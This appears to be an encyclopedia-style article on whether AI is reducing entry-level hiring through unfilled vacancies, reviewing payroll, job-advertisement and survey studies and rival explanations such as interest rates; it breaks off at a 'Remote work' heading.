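# Job displacement through unfilled vacancies and gradual human disempowerment

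## How jobs disappear when vacancies are left unfilled

An employer can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing staff who resign, retire or reach the end of a contract. It can also take on more work without creating the jobs that work would once have required. Both are unfilled vacancies in a broader sense than the "job openings" of official statistics, which count only posts for which an employer is actively recruiting. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have debated whether AI leads employers to cut jobs in these ways, especially entry-level jobs.

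Some AI researchers connect these lost jobs to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, so each job that goes to a machine slightly reduces that need.

### Hires, separations and four ways to employ fewer people

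Staff numbers obey a simple identity:

*employment next year = employment this year + hires − separations*

A separation is any end of a job, whether by resignation, retirement, dismissal or the expiry of a contract. By definition, the change in employment equals hires minus separations. This identity doesn't explain by itself why employment falls, but it narrows the possible causes to fewer hires or more separations.

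For an age group, the sum needs one more term. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) add a remainder that includes people who age into or out of the group. This term is large for young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 are spread evenly across the four ages, about a quarter of them turn 26 each year. An employer that recruits workers at 22 and then stops hiring would have nobody in the group four years later, even if no one had left the company.

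An employer that wants fewer people has four choices. A general hiring freeze stops recruitment for all posts, usually for a limited time. Not backfilling applies to a single post. When someone leaves, the employer gives the tasks to colleagues or to software instead of hiring a replacement. An employer can also increase output without adding staff, where growth once required new hires. The fourth choice is dismissal, the only one that removes current staff rather than limiting hiring.

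The table shows the effect of each choice over one year at a firm of 1,000 people. The firm loses 15% of its staff a year through resignation and retirement, and until now it has replaced everyone who left.

| Choice | People leaving | People hired | Staff at year end | Jobs missing against the old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone, no growth | 150 | 150 | 1,000 | 0 |
| General hiring freeze | 150 | 0 | 850 | 150 |
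| Backfill 60% of departures | 150 | 90 | 940 | 60 |
| Output grows 6%, no posts added | 150 | 150 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Dismiss 60, replace all who resign or retire | 210 | 150 | 940 | 60 |

The same 60 jobs are missing at the end of all three years, but only dismissal requires anyone to receive notice. When the firm grows without adding posts, its payroll does not shrink, so the jobs are missing only in comparison with the 1,060 people it would once have needed.

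Growing without hiring may currently be the most common of these choices, at least among firms that use AI heavily. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, interviewed people at 58 of its American business customers. According to Neely's summary, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the firms said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the post. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without extra staff, and about a third came from firms leaving posts empty after someone resigned. Ten firms hired more, mainly to roll out AI tools.

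The firms were customers of the vendor they were talking to. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy, so the shares are not national figures. Many of the firms had also cut back on contractors, especially abroad. Contractors are often on another company's payroll, so a firm can truthfully report no layoffs while people elsewhere lose their work.

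Anthropic's staffing illustrates how hard it is to detect missing jobs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, while the whole company tripled in size within a year. If technical staff also tripled, there were 42 juniors at the end for every 21 at the start, but the old mix would have produced 63. The number of junior jobs still grew, so the loss appears only when the 42 is compared with the 63.

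### How fast attrition can go

Attrition is the fall in staff numbers when people leave and the employer does not replace them. If a share *s* of the staff leaves each year and the employer replaces a share *r* of the leavers, the number of staff is multiplied each year by 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). For a firm that starts with 1,000 people, loses 15% of its staff each year and replaces 60% of the leavers, this factor is 1 − 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.94. Without dismissing anyone, the firm shrinks to 940 people after one year, 884 after two and about 734 after five.

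A firm that shrinks only by leaving vacancies unfilled can shrink no faster than people leave. If 15% leave each year, a firm of 1,000 that hires nobody has 850 people after one year and 444 after five. If only 5% leave each year, it still has 774 after five years and takes more than thirteen years to halve. At either rate, an employer that must cut a third of its staff within a year has to dismiss people.

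Attrition also slows when many employers cut recruitment at the same time, since many people resign because they have found another job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, found that both separation and hiring rates have fallen since 2022. If the rate of leaving in the example drops from 15% to 10%, the firm has about 815 people after five years instead of 734.

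This ceiling does not apply when a firm grows without hiring, because the number of jobs never created then depends on how fast demand for the firm's output rises. A firm that used to add staff at 10% a year and now stays at 1,000 employees has about 610 fewer jobs after five years than it would have had at its old growth rate.

Whichever of these routes the employer takes, most of the people who lose out are outside the firm. In the example, the firm used to hire 150 people a year. In the first year of partial backfilling it hires 90, so a 6% fall in staff means a 40% fall in hiring. By the fifth year it hires about 70. Over the five years it hires roughly 400 people instead of 750, while the people who already worked there lose nothing. Applicants leaving college have no job to stay in if they are turned away, as experienced applicants usually do.

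### Why employers prefer an empty post to a dismissal

Dismissing workers costs an employer money immediately, though the amount depends on the country. American federal law does not require severance pay, but employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In the European Union, an employer planning collective redundancies must first consult workers' representatives. Dismissed workers may also sue. An employer that leaves a post empty avoids all of this, and Neely adds that a hiring freeze is also easier inside the company, because it needs no announcement and leaves no one to push back. Legal costs cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the firms that Anthropic interviewed described very few dismissals even though they work under fairly light American rules.

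Morale probably matters more. Layoffs unsettle the people who remain, which is a bigger problem when the employer is automating. It often needs staff to explain how a job works before software can take it over, and they have little reason to help if colleagues have just lost their jobs that way. In Faisal's account of the interviews, automation drives led from the top could raise fears about job security and provoke resistance from the experts the project needed.

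A firm can also gain by waiting when it is unsure whether a technology will work. Suppose that severance costs half a year's pay, that recruiting and training a replacement costs the same, and that the firm will learn within six months whether an AI tool can do a certain job. If it dismisses the worker now, it pays severance, and it must also pay for a replacement if the tool fails. If it waits and the tool fails, it has lost nothing, because it needed the worker anyway. If it waits and the tool succeeds, it has paid six months' salary for work the tool could have done, and it still has to pay severance. At even odds, dismissing the worker now costs three-quarters of a year's pay on average, and waiting costs half a year's pay.

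On these numbers, waiting is cheaper if the chance of failure is above one in three and more expensive if it is below. Employers may therefore prefer attrition only in the early stages of adoption, since they have less reason to wait for resignations once they are confident in a tool.

Finally, existing staff know things that no recruit knows, such as which client always pays late or why an old system must not restart on a Friday. Economists call this firm-specific skill. It takes slow first months and colleagues' time to build, and the employer loses it when it dismisses someone. Meng and Chen point out that seniority rules can protect this skill while concentrating exits among recent hires. In that case, newcomers fare worst even when employers do dismiss people.

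Attrition also has a drawback: the employer does not choose who leaves. People with the best outside offers tend to go first, and posts become vacant in departments where AI is no help. This is one reason to expect firms to mix methods, filling only some vacancies in most areas and dismissing workers where a whole function has become redundant.

### Entry posts as a place of training and selection

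In 1971 the American economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore described how many large employers fill most of their posts from within, an arrangement they called an internal labour market. Outsiders can join only at certain levels, which they called ports of entry, and then climb a job ladder by promotion. The firm's own rules on pay and seniority govern their progress more than the outside market does. In Meng and Chen's summary of the idea, entry posts let an employer screen workers, teach them the firm's routines and build a pool of candidates for promotion.

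Job ladders help explain how a retirement at 65 can leave a 22-year-old without a job. When a department head retires, the firm promotes a manager to replace them and an analyst to replace the manager, so the only vacancy open to outside applicants is for a junior analyst. If the firm leaves that vacancy unfilled, the remaining employees all keep their jobs and two are promoted, but new entrants have one fewer job to apply for.

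An employer who hires juniors gets their work, finds out which of them are good, and some years later has skilled employees. AI that drafts memos and cleans data replaces only the work, but the work used to pay for the other two benefits. Once a trainee's output no longer covers the wage, the employer has to treat the post as an investment, and a competitor can hire the trained person away before the investment pays off. Each firm then has a reason to leave training to others. Neely reports that one company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. But juniors learn what to doubt in the results by writing and defending those queries.

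AI could also increase entry-level hiring if it raises the output of inexperienced people more than that of experts, because juniors would then be better value for employers. Meng and Chen cite research on both sides, including a study that associates the coding assistant Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The theory of internal labour markets explains why the loss of entry-level posts matters, but it does not establish whether AI will cause that loss.

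### How researchers score exposure to AI

To test whether AI is linked to the loss of entry-level jobs, researchers first need to identify the jobs it could affect. They use AI exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for.

The most widely used exposure score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used the US government's O\*NET database, which breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task, human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. They labelled the task E1 if the model alone could do so, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 otherwise. The usual score for an occupation, β, is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus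 half the share labelled E2. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, three of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

A second group of scores is based on how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts conversations with Claude by work task. It also separates automation use, in which a person hands over a task with little further input, from complementary use, in which the person works through the task with the model. Under the definition in Anthropic (2026), a request to translate a document and a round of edits to an email are both automation.

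Anthropic used these data to build a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related conversations. Automation use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Observed exposure is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, it covers 33% of tasks, while the theoretical measure β covers 94%. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, and 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

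Both measures use a weight of one half, but Meng and Chen point out that it means different things. In β, it marks tasks that need extra software, while in observed exposure it marks tasks that still involve a person. The measures also aren't independent, because observed exposure uses β as a filter, so a finding that holds under both is less well tested than it may seem.

Neither score measures job loss or whether an employer has adopted AI. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly chose not to distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, so a high β is compatible with more hiring as well as less. Observed exposure gives more weight to automation, but it covers only Claude use, and automating a task is far from eliminating a job.

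The β scores also date from early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the exercise with three newer models, in which mean exposure differed 3.6-fold under the same rubric. Disagreement was greatest for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues connect this to tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. A list of tasks mostly leaves out such knowledge and is far better suited to codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. The list is also American, so researchers in Denmark and Britain have had to translate it into their own classifications of jobs.

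A more basic limitation for studying entry-level work is that the scores apply to whole occupations. A trainee accountant and an accountant with twenty years' practice get the same score, although their daily work may be quite different. In an Anthropic survey of Claude users about how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, people with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year.

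## The view that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring

The case that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring depends mainly on comparisons between age groups. Since AI exposure scores cover whole occupations, researchers can compare how beginners and experienced workers in the same occupation are doing. A fall in customer spending should hurt both groups, but if AI is taking over beginners' work, young people should lose out while their older colleagues keep their jobs.

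However, any hiring slowdown hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job, so researchers also compare young people in occupations exposed to AI with those in other occupations. A general slowdown would harm both groups, so a gap between them needs another explanation.

### Young workers in more and less exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made both comparisons using American payroll records, in a study they revised in August 2026. The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million workers. The researchers used a balanced panel, keeping only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a client would not look like a change in employment. The panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

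They ranked occupations by β, the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Suppose each group started with 1,000 young workers. The exposed group would now have 890 and the other group 1,100, leaving the exposed group 210 workers, or 19%, below the 1,100 it would have had if it had kept pace.

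The study's headline figure of 19% measures how far one group has fallen behind another, not how many young people have lost a job. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported 13%, but that figure is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

For the age group as a whole, the fall and the rise nearly cancel out:

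| Occupations | Share of jobs held by 22–25s, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | about −6 points |
| Other three fifths | 43% | +10% | about +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment rose by 6% across the panel and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report no sign of widespread job losses from AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the panel, so their losses barely affect the total.

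The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The gap also appears with five other exposure measures, and on each of them employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falls by 10% to 13%. But about 30% of the job titles were missing, and the researchers filled in many of them from the same person's earlier or later records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth with the highest β scores is down 12% with these additions and 8% without them. The panel also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and its employment grew about twice as fast as the national total.

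Young workers' losses were also larger in places where people use AI more. In the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their labour force, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This evidence is only suggestive, because states that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

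Youth employment in South Korea has fallen similarly. On 18 August 2026 the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, published an analysis of pension records and labour force surveys. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the jobs lost, or 94%. These industries include IT services, publishing, computer programming and professional services (IANS, 2026). Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, 173,000 of them in highly exposed industries.

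The losses have continued since the Bank's previous analysis, in October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder* reports that this analysis found 211,000 fewer youth jobs over the three years to July 2025, 208,000 of them in highly exposed work. If the Bank defined high exposure the same way both times, highly exposed work lost another 60,000 youth jobs in the eleven months after July 2025.

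Young graduates in South Korea used to have a similar unemployment rate to young people with two-year degrees or less. Their rate is now 7.0%, against 5.4% for the less educated group. Oh Samil, who heads the Bank's employment research team, attributes the gap to AI replacing the analytical work that graduates usually do.

Part of the fall in South Korea is due to the country having fewer young people every year. But a shrinking population should reduce youth employment across the whole economy, and nearly all of these losses were in industries exposed to AI. Korean firms had also long preferred experienced recruits and had been cutting back on training, and Oh thinks AI sped up a change that had already begun.

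The American and Korean figures do not establish that AI caused the losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They note that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They also point out, in favour of an AI explanation, that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

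### What happened at firms that adopted AI

An exposure score doesn't show whether an employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for more direct evidence in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by comparing firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. The latest version, from May 2026, uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,111 American firms to follow employment from 2015 to early 2025.

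They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for what they call a GenAI integrator, someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 198.8 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which left about 603,000, and then used a language model to separate real integrator jobs from advertisements that only mentioned AI in passing. This left about 132,000 advertisements from 10,433 firms, which were under 4% of the sample but had 16% of the jobs.

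This method misses firms whose staff use AI without a formal plan. Some firms that use AI therefore end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small. Still, the method seems to pick out firms that use more AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of LinkedIn job descriptions that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

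Hosseini and Lichtinger used difference-in-differences. They took the change in junior employment at adopters and subtracted the change at other firms over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affects all firms equally. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

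A second comparison set juniors against seniors at the same firm, so that anything slowing the whole firm would cancel out, and again showed a fall of about 9%. At adopting firms, junior employment in highly exposed jobs fell by about 7% relative to less exposed jobs, while the same comparison for seniors showed no fall. Graduates of mid-ranking universities lost more than those from the most or least prestigious ones.

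The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when few of them had advertised for an integrator. From September 2021, when the advertisement data begin, to the end of 2022, only about 30 firms a month placed their first such advertisement, for a total of roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that the release of ChatGPT changed what firms expected, and that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they thought AI would soon do, but they could not test this directly. They add that the decline may prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

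Another possibility is that something other than AI hit the same kind of firm in early 2023. Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services. At the time, technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom, and interest rates were rising. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the result held when they compared firms within the same industry, and they found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to changes in interest rates.

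Their best answer to this objection was to align firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment at adopters showed no unusual movement in the eight quarters before that date. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards, and after eight quarters it was 8% lower. A single shock in early 2023 should not produce declines timed to each firm's own advertisement. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that firms stopped hiring well in advance, because junior employment should then have fallen before the advertisement.

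Even if adoption reduced junior employment at these firms, the national loss could be smaller. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a theoretical paper on how juniors learn from experts, mentions anecdotal press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If such moves are common, they raise junior employment at non-adopters and widen the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters without changing the total number of junior jobs.

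### Hiring, departures and pay

Both American studies attribute most of the decline in junior employment to reduced hiring rather than to more people leaving. In the payroll records, young people's separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers had been pushing young people out of exposed jobs, separation rates there should have risen. Hiring rates for the two groups of occupations diverged after 2022. Tucker found a similar fall in entry-level hiring in Census Bureau records, and employers interviewed by Anthropic also described one.

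In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, fewer juniors left firms that adopted AI than left other firms, which alone would have raised junior employment. But junior hiring fell by considerably more than departures did. Promotions, which also reduce the number of juniors, rose slightly.

South Korea is a partial exception, because young people there are losing existing jobs more often as well as finding it harder to get new ones. Their share of new hires fell from an average of 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026. Asia Business Daily reports that the number of young people losing jobs in exposed industries rose from 37,000 in 2016–2019 to 49,000 in the past four years.

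Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, although beginners' pay might be expected to fall if employers want fewer of them. Averages can mislead here, because a firm that stops hiring is left with longer-serving and better-paid staff. The researchers therefore looked separately at new hires and found no clear link between exposure and young people's starting pay. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.

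Young applicants face fewer openings, but at about the usual base pay. This may be because wages are slow to change, or because two effects cancel out. When AI removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work takes more skill and may pay better, whereas removing the difficult parts lowers the skill an employer has to pay for. The payroll data could also miss some of the adjustment in pay, because they leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations exposed to AI.

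### Automation and complementary use

If AI is responsible, employment should fall most where people hand whole tasks over to it, and less where they work with it on tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. They estimated the effects of automation use, complementary use and total use of Claude together, so that heavy use alone would not be mistaken for automation.

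Only automation use had a clear link with falling employment among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation use was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one at the edge of the top sixth. The gap was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30, and under 1 point for people over 40. Complementary use had no significant link with young people's employment, but employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points faster where such use was higher.

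These results used conversations from early 2025. With later conversations, the figure for the youngest group was about 8 points. The researchers regard the combination of automation and age as their most direct evidence of how AI affects employment, since rising interest rates or the spread of remote work would not obviously produce it. The measure is limited because it comes from users of a single product, who may not work the same way as the employers in the payroll data.

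The Bank of Korea similarly found that youth employment fell further in industries where AI automated a larger part of the work than in those where it mostly assisted people. Hosseini and Lichtinger also used Anthropic's data and found that handing tasks over to AI accounted for more than half of AI use in occupations with mostly junior staff, compared with 40% in senior occupations.

### Why AI would replace beginners first

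The usual explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. A law graduate has learned the rules on breach of contract from textbooks, and a language model's training data contain the same rules. A lawyer with twenty years' practice can tell when a client would do better to settle, and has probably never written down how. New recruits mostly have codified knowledge, so AI competes with them directly. An experienced lawyer can use AI for first drafts because they know enough to spot the mistakes.

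The Bank of Korea gives much the same explanation. According to MLex's *AI-driven automation hits youth employment harder, Bank of Korea study finds*, the Bank also counts social skills among the things AI complements.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly tested the idea by scoring occupations for codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score combines the formal education a job requires with subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score combines required work experience and on-the-job training with activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

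The link between tacit knowledge and senior employment holds when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, but the link between codified knowledge and weak entry-level employment is no longer significant. Because they measured codified knowledge partly by education, a slump in graduate hiring from any cause could produce the same pattern.

There is also an awkward finding to explain. In experiments, generative AI tends to help beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support staff in which AI raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. This should make juniors better value for employers. Their answer is that experiments keep each person's tasks the same, whereas a firm can change who does what. They divide the change in demand for junior work into three parts:

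*change in junior hours = − hours on tasks AI takes over ± change in hours on tasks juniors keep + hours on tasks juniors take over from seniors*

Suppose a firm's juniors work 100 hours a week in total. AI takes over tasks that used 30 of those hours and makes the juniors 25% more productive at the rest. If the firm still needs the same amount of each task, the remaining 70 hours of work now take 56, so it needs 44% fewer junior hours. To keep all its juniors busy, the firm would have to expand or give them 44 hours of work that seniors used to do.

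Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of these shifts by comparing the tasks listed in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms before and after ChatGPT's release. At firms that adopted AI, highly exposed tasks became rarer in junior advertisements but not in senior ones, though the result for juniors alone is only marginally significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks. Their model holds each firm's output fixed, which leaves out expansion, so it explains why a firm of a given size would need fewer juniors but cannot predict total junior employment.

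A larger sample of advertisements shows that senior jobs are also changing. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI. Average exposure was lower after mid-2023. About 52% of the decline came from firms shifting recruitment towards less exposed jobs, and about 39% from firms rewriting jobs they continued to advertise to include fewer exposed tasks. A mixture of the two accounted for the rest.

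Junior job advertisements changed in both ways, so even beginners who find a job may be doing different work from their predecessors. But senior advertisements were more exposed on average and began to change earlier. This is consistent with the payroll figures, because a firm can change which senior people it recruits without losing the ones it has. However, it is evidence against the simplest form of the codified-knowledge explanation, in which AI affects only beginners' work.

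### When managers would choose AI over a new recruit

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran an experiment to test whether the type of task affects the choice between AI and a junior employee. Between June and August 2026, they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and consultancy. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees typically do.

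The researchers randomly assigned each firm one of two descriptions of that work. One described standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The other described tasks that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

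The average answer was 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex ones, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. This moved the average from slightly above the midpoint of the scale to slightly below it. Managers also thought it more important for a person to check the AI's results when the tasks were complex, but the difference was only 0.15 points because they already rated this at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks.

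Both descriptions were of entry-level work, so the difference comes from the tasks, not seniority. This supports the idea that juniors are vulnerable because of the tasks employers usually give them. Rost and Stephany argue that if firms needed fewer juniors only because AI made each one more productive, the type of task should have made no difference. If the tasks are the cause, employers could protect entry-level jobs by including more work that requires judgement, provided that people straight out of education can do it.

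Before reading either description, about 31% of the managers said they expected to hire fewer entry-level employees over the next two years because of AI, while 5.5% expected to hire more and 63% expected no effect. For experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany rejected their hypothesis that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people. AI can make experienced staff more productive without making firms want more of them.

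The managers were answering about a hypothetical situation and guessing about the future, and they may behave differently with a real vacancy and a real budget. The percentages also count firms, not jobs, so hiring by a few fast-growing employers could outweigh small cuts at many others. Firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected another fall were more likely to think AI would reduce their entry-level hiring (42%) than firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline (29%). Struggling firms may have more reason to use AI to save money, or their managers may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

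## The view that other causes explain most of the decline

Four other changes could each have reduced young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, even if no firm had ever used it, because these occupations are mostly office jobs and many require a degree. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many office jobs had become partly remote, the pandemic had disrupted the schooling of people now looking for a first job, and employers in general were hiring less.

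Economists who favour these explanations mostly accept that entry-level work has declined in occupations exposed to AI, but they dispute how much of the decline AI caused.

### How much each explanation narrows the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of the explanations using their payroll records. They compared employment growth since November 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. They then controlled for other features of the occupations, which roughly means comparing only occupations that are alike in a given feature. If this shrinks the gap in growth, that feature, or something associated with it, may explain part of the gap.

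| Controlled for | Gap by June 2026 (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

These figures differ slightly from the study's headline figure of 19% because they compare only the top and bottom fifths, at firms with records going back to January 2018.

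Controlling for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little on these measures, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically significant, though the confidence interval includes both zero and a gap as large as the original. The critics also dispute some of the measures used for the controls, and errors in those measures would make the controls less reliable.

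### Interest rates and timing

The argument that interest rates explain most of the decline rests mainly on timing. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in forty years, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

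Higher interest rates make it more expensive for firms to finance growth. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the occupations most exposed to AI were hurt most by higher rates because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. In their view, the fall in employment after November 2022 was a delayed effect of weaker hiring, since a firm that stops recruiting shrinks only as people leave.

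They also doubt that firms could have responded to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until that August. At the end of the year, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. However, firms can stop hiring before they have a working tool, and Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested that some cut recruitment because of what they expected AI to do.

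*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares occupations scoring at least 0.2 on Anthropic's observed exposure score with the rest. Job advertisements fell further in the exposed occupations, but here too the gap opened before 2022, and its trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release. The gap also stopped growing after 2023, which is hard to reconcile with AI gradually replacing more people.

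Job advertisements for junior and senior posts in the exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen more than senior ones. The New York Fed economists concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

Fortune (2026) contrasts this result with a Goldman Sachs analysis that separated AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them, and says the New York Fed used a single measure for both. That is only partly fair, because Anthropic's score gives automation twice the weight of complementary use. But an occupation with a lot of complementary use can still get the same score as one that uses AI less but mostly for automation.

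Job advertisements can also differ from actual hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Advertisements and hiring had already diverged in early 2020. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements fell further in exposed occupations than in others that spring, but hiring in the payroll records fell less in exposed occupations.

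Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI also did worse than average whether their occupation's sensitivity to rates was high or low.

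The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in this reply. The estimates of sensitivity come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect goods-producing industries, so they may miss what happened to software and consulting in 2022. They also cover workers of all ages, and young people may be more sensitive to rates than older workers.

The better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued while rates levelled off and then fell. Using Census Bureau records, Tucker also found that interest rates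 played only a limited role.

In their February reply to the critics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that other factors probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024. They reported a stricter test that compared young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm, and the gap became noticeable only in 2024. A start in 2024 is easier to reconcile with AI, because firms had had more time to adopt it. However, the researchers have since found that these same-firm estimates are sensitive to how they process the data, so the date is uncertain.

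### Remote work

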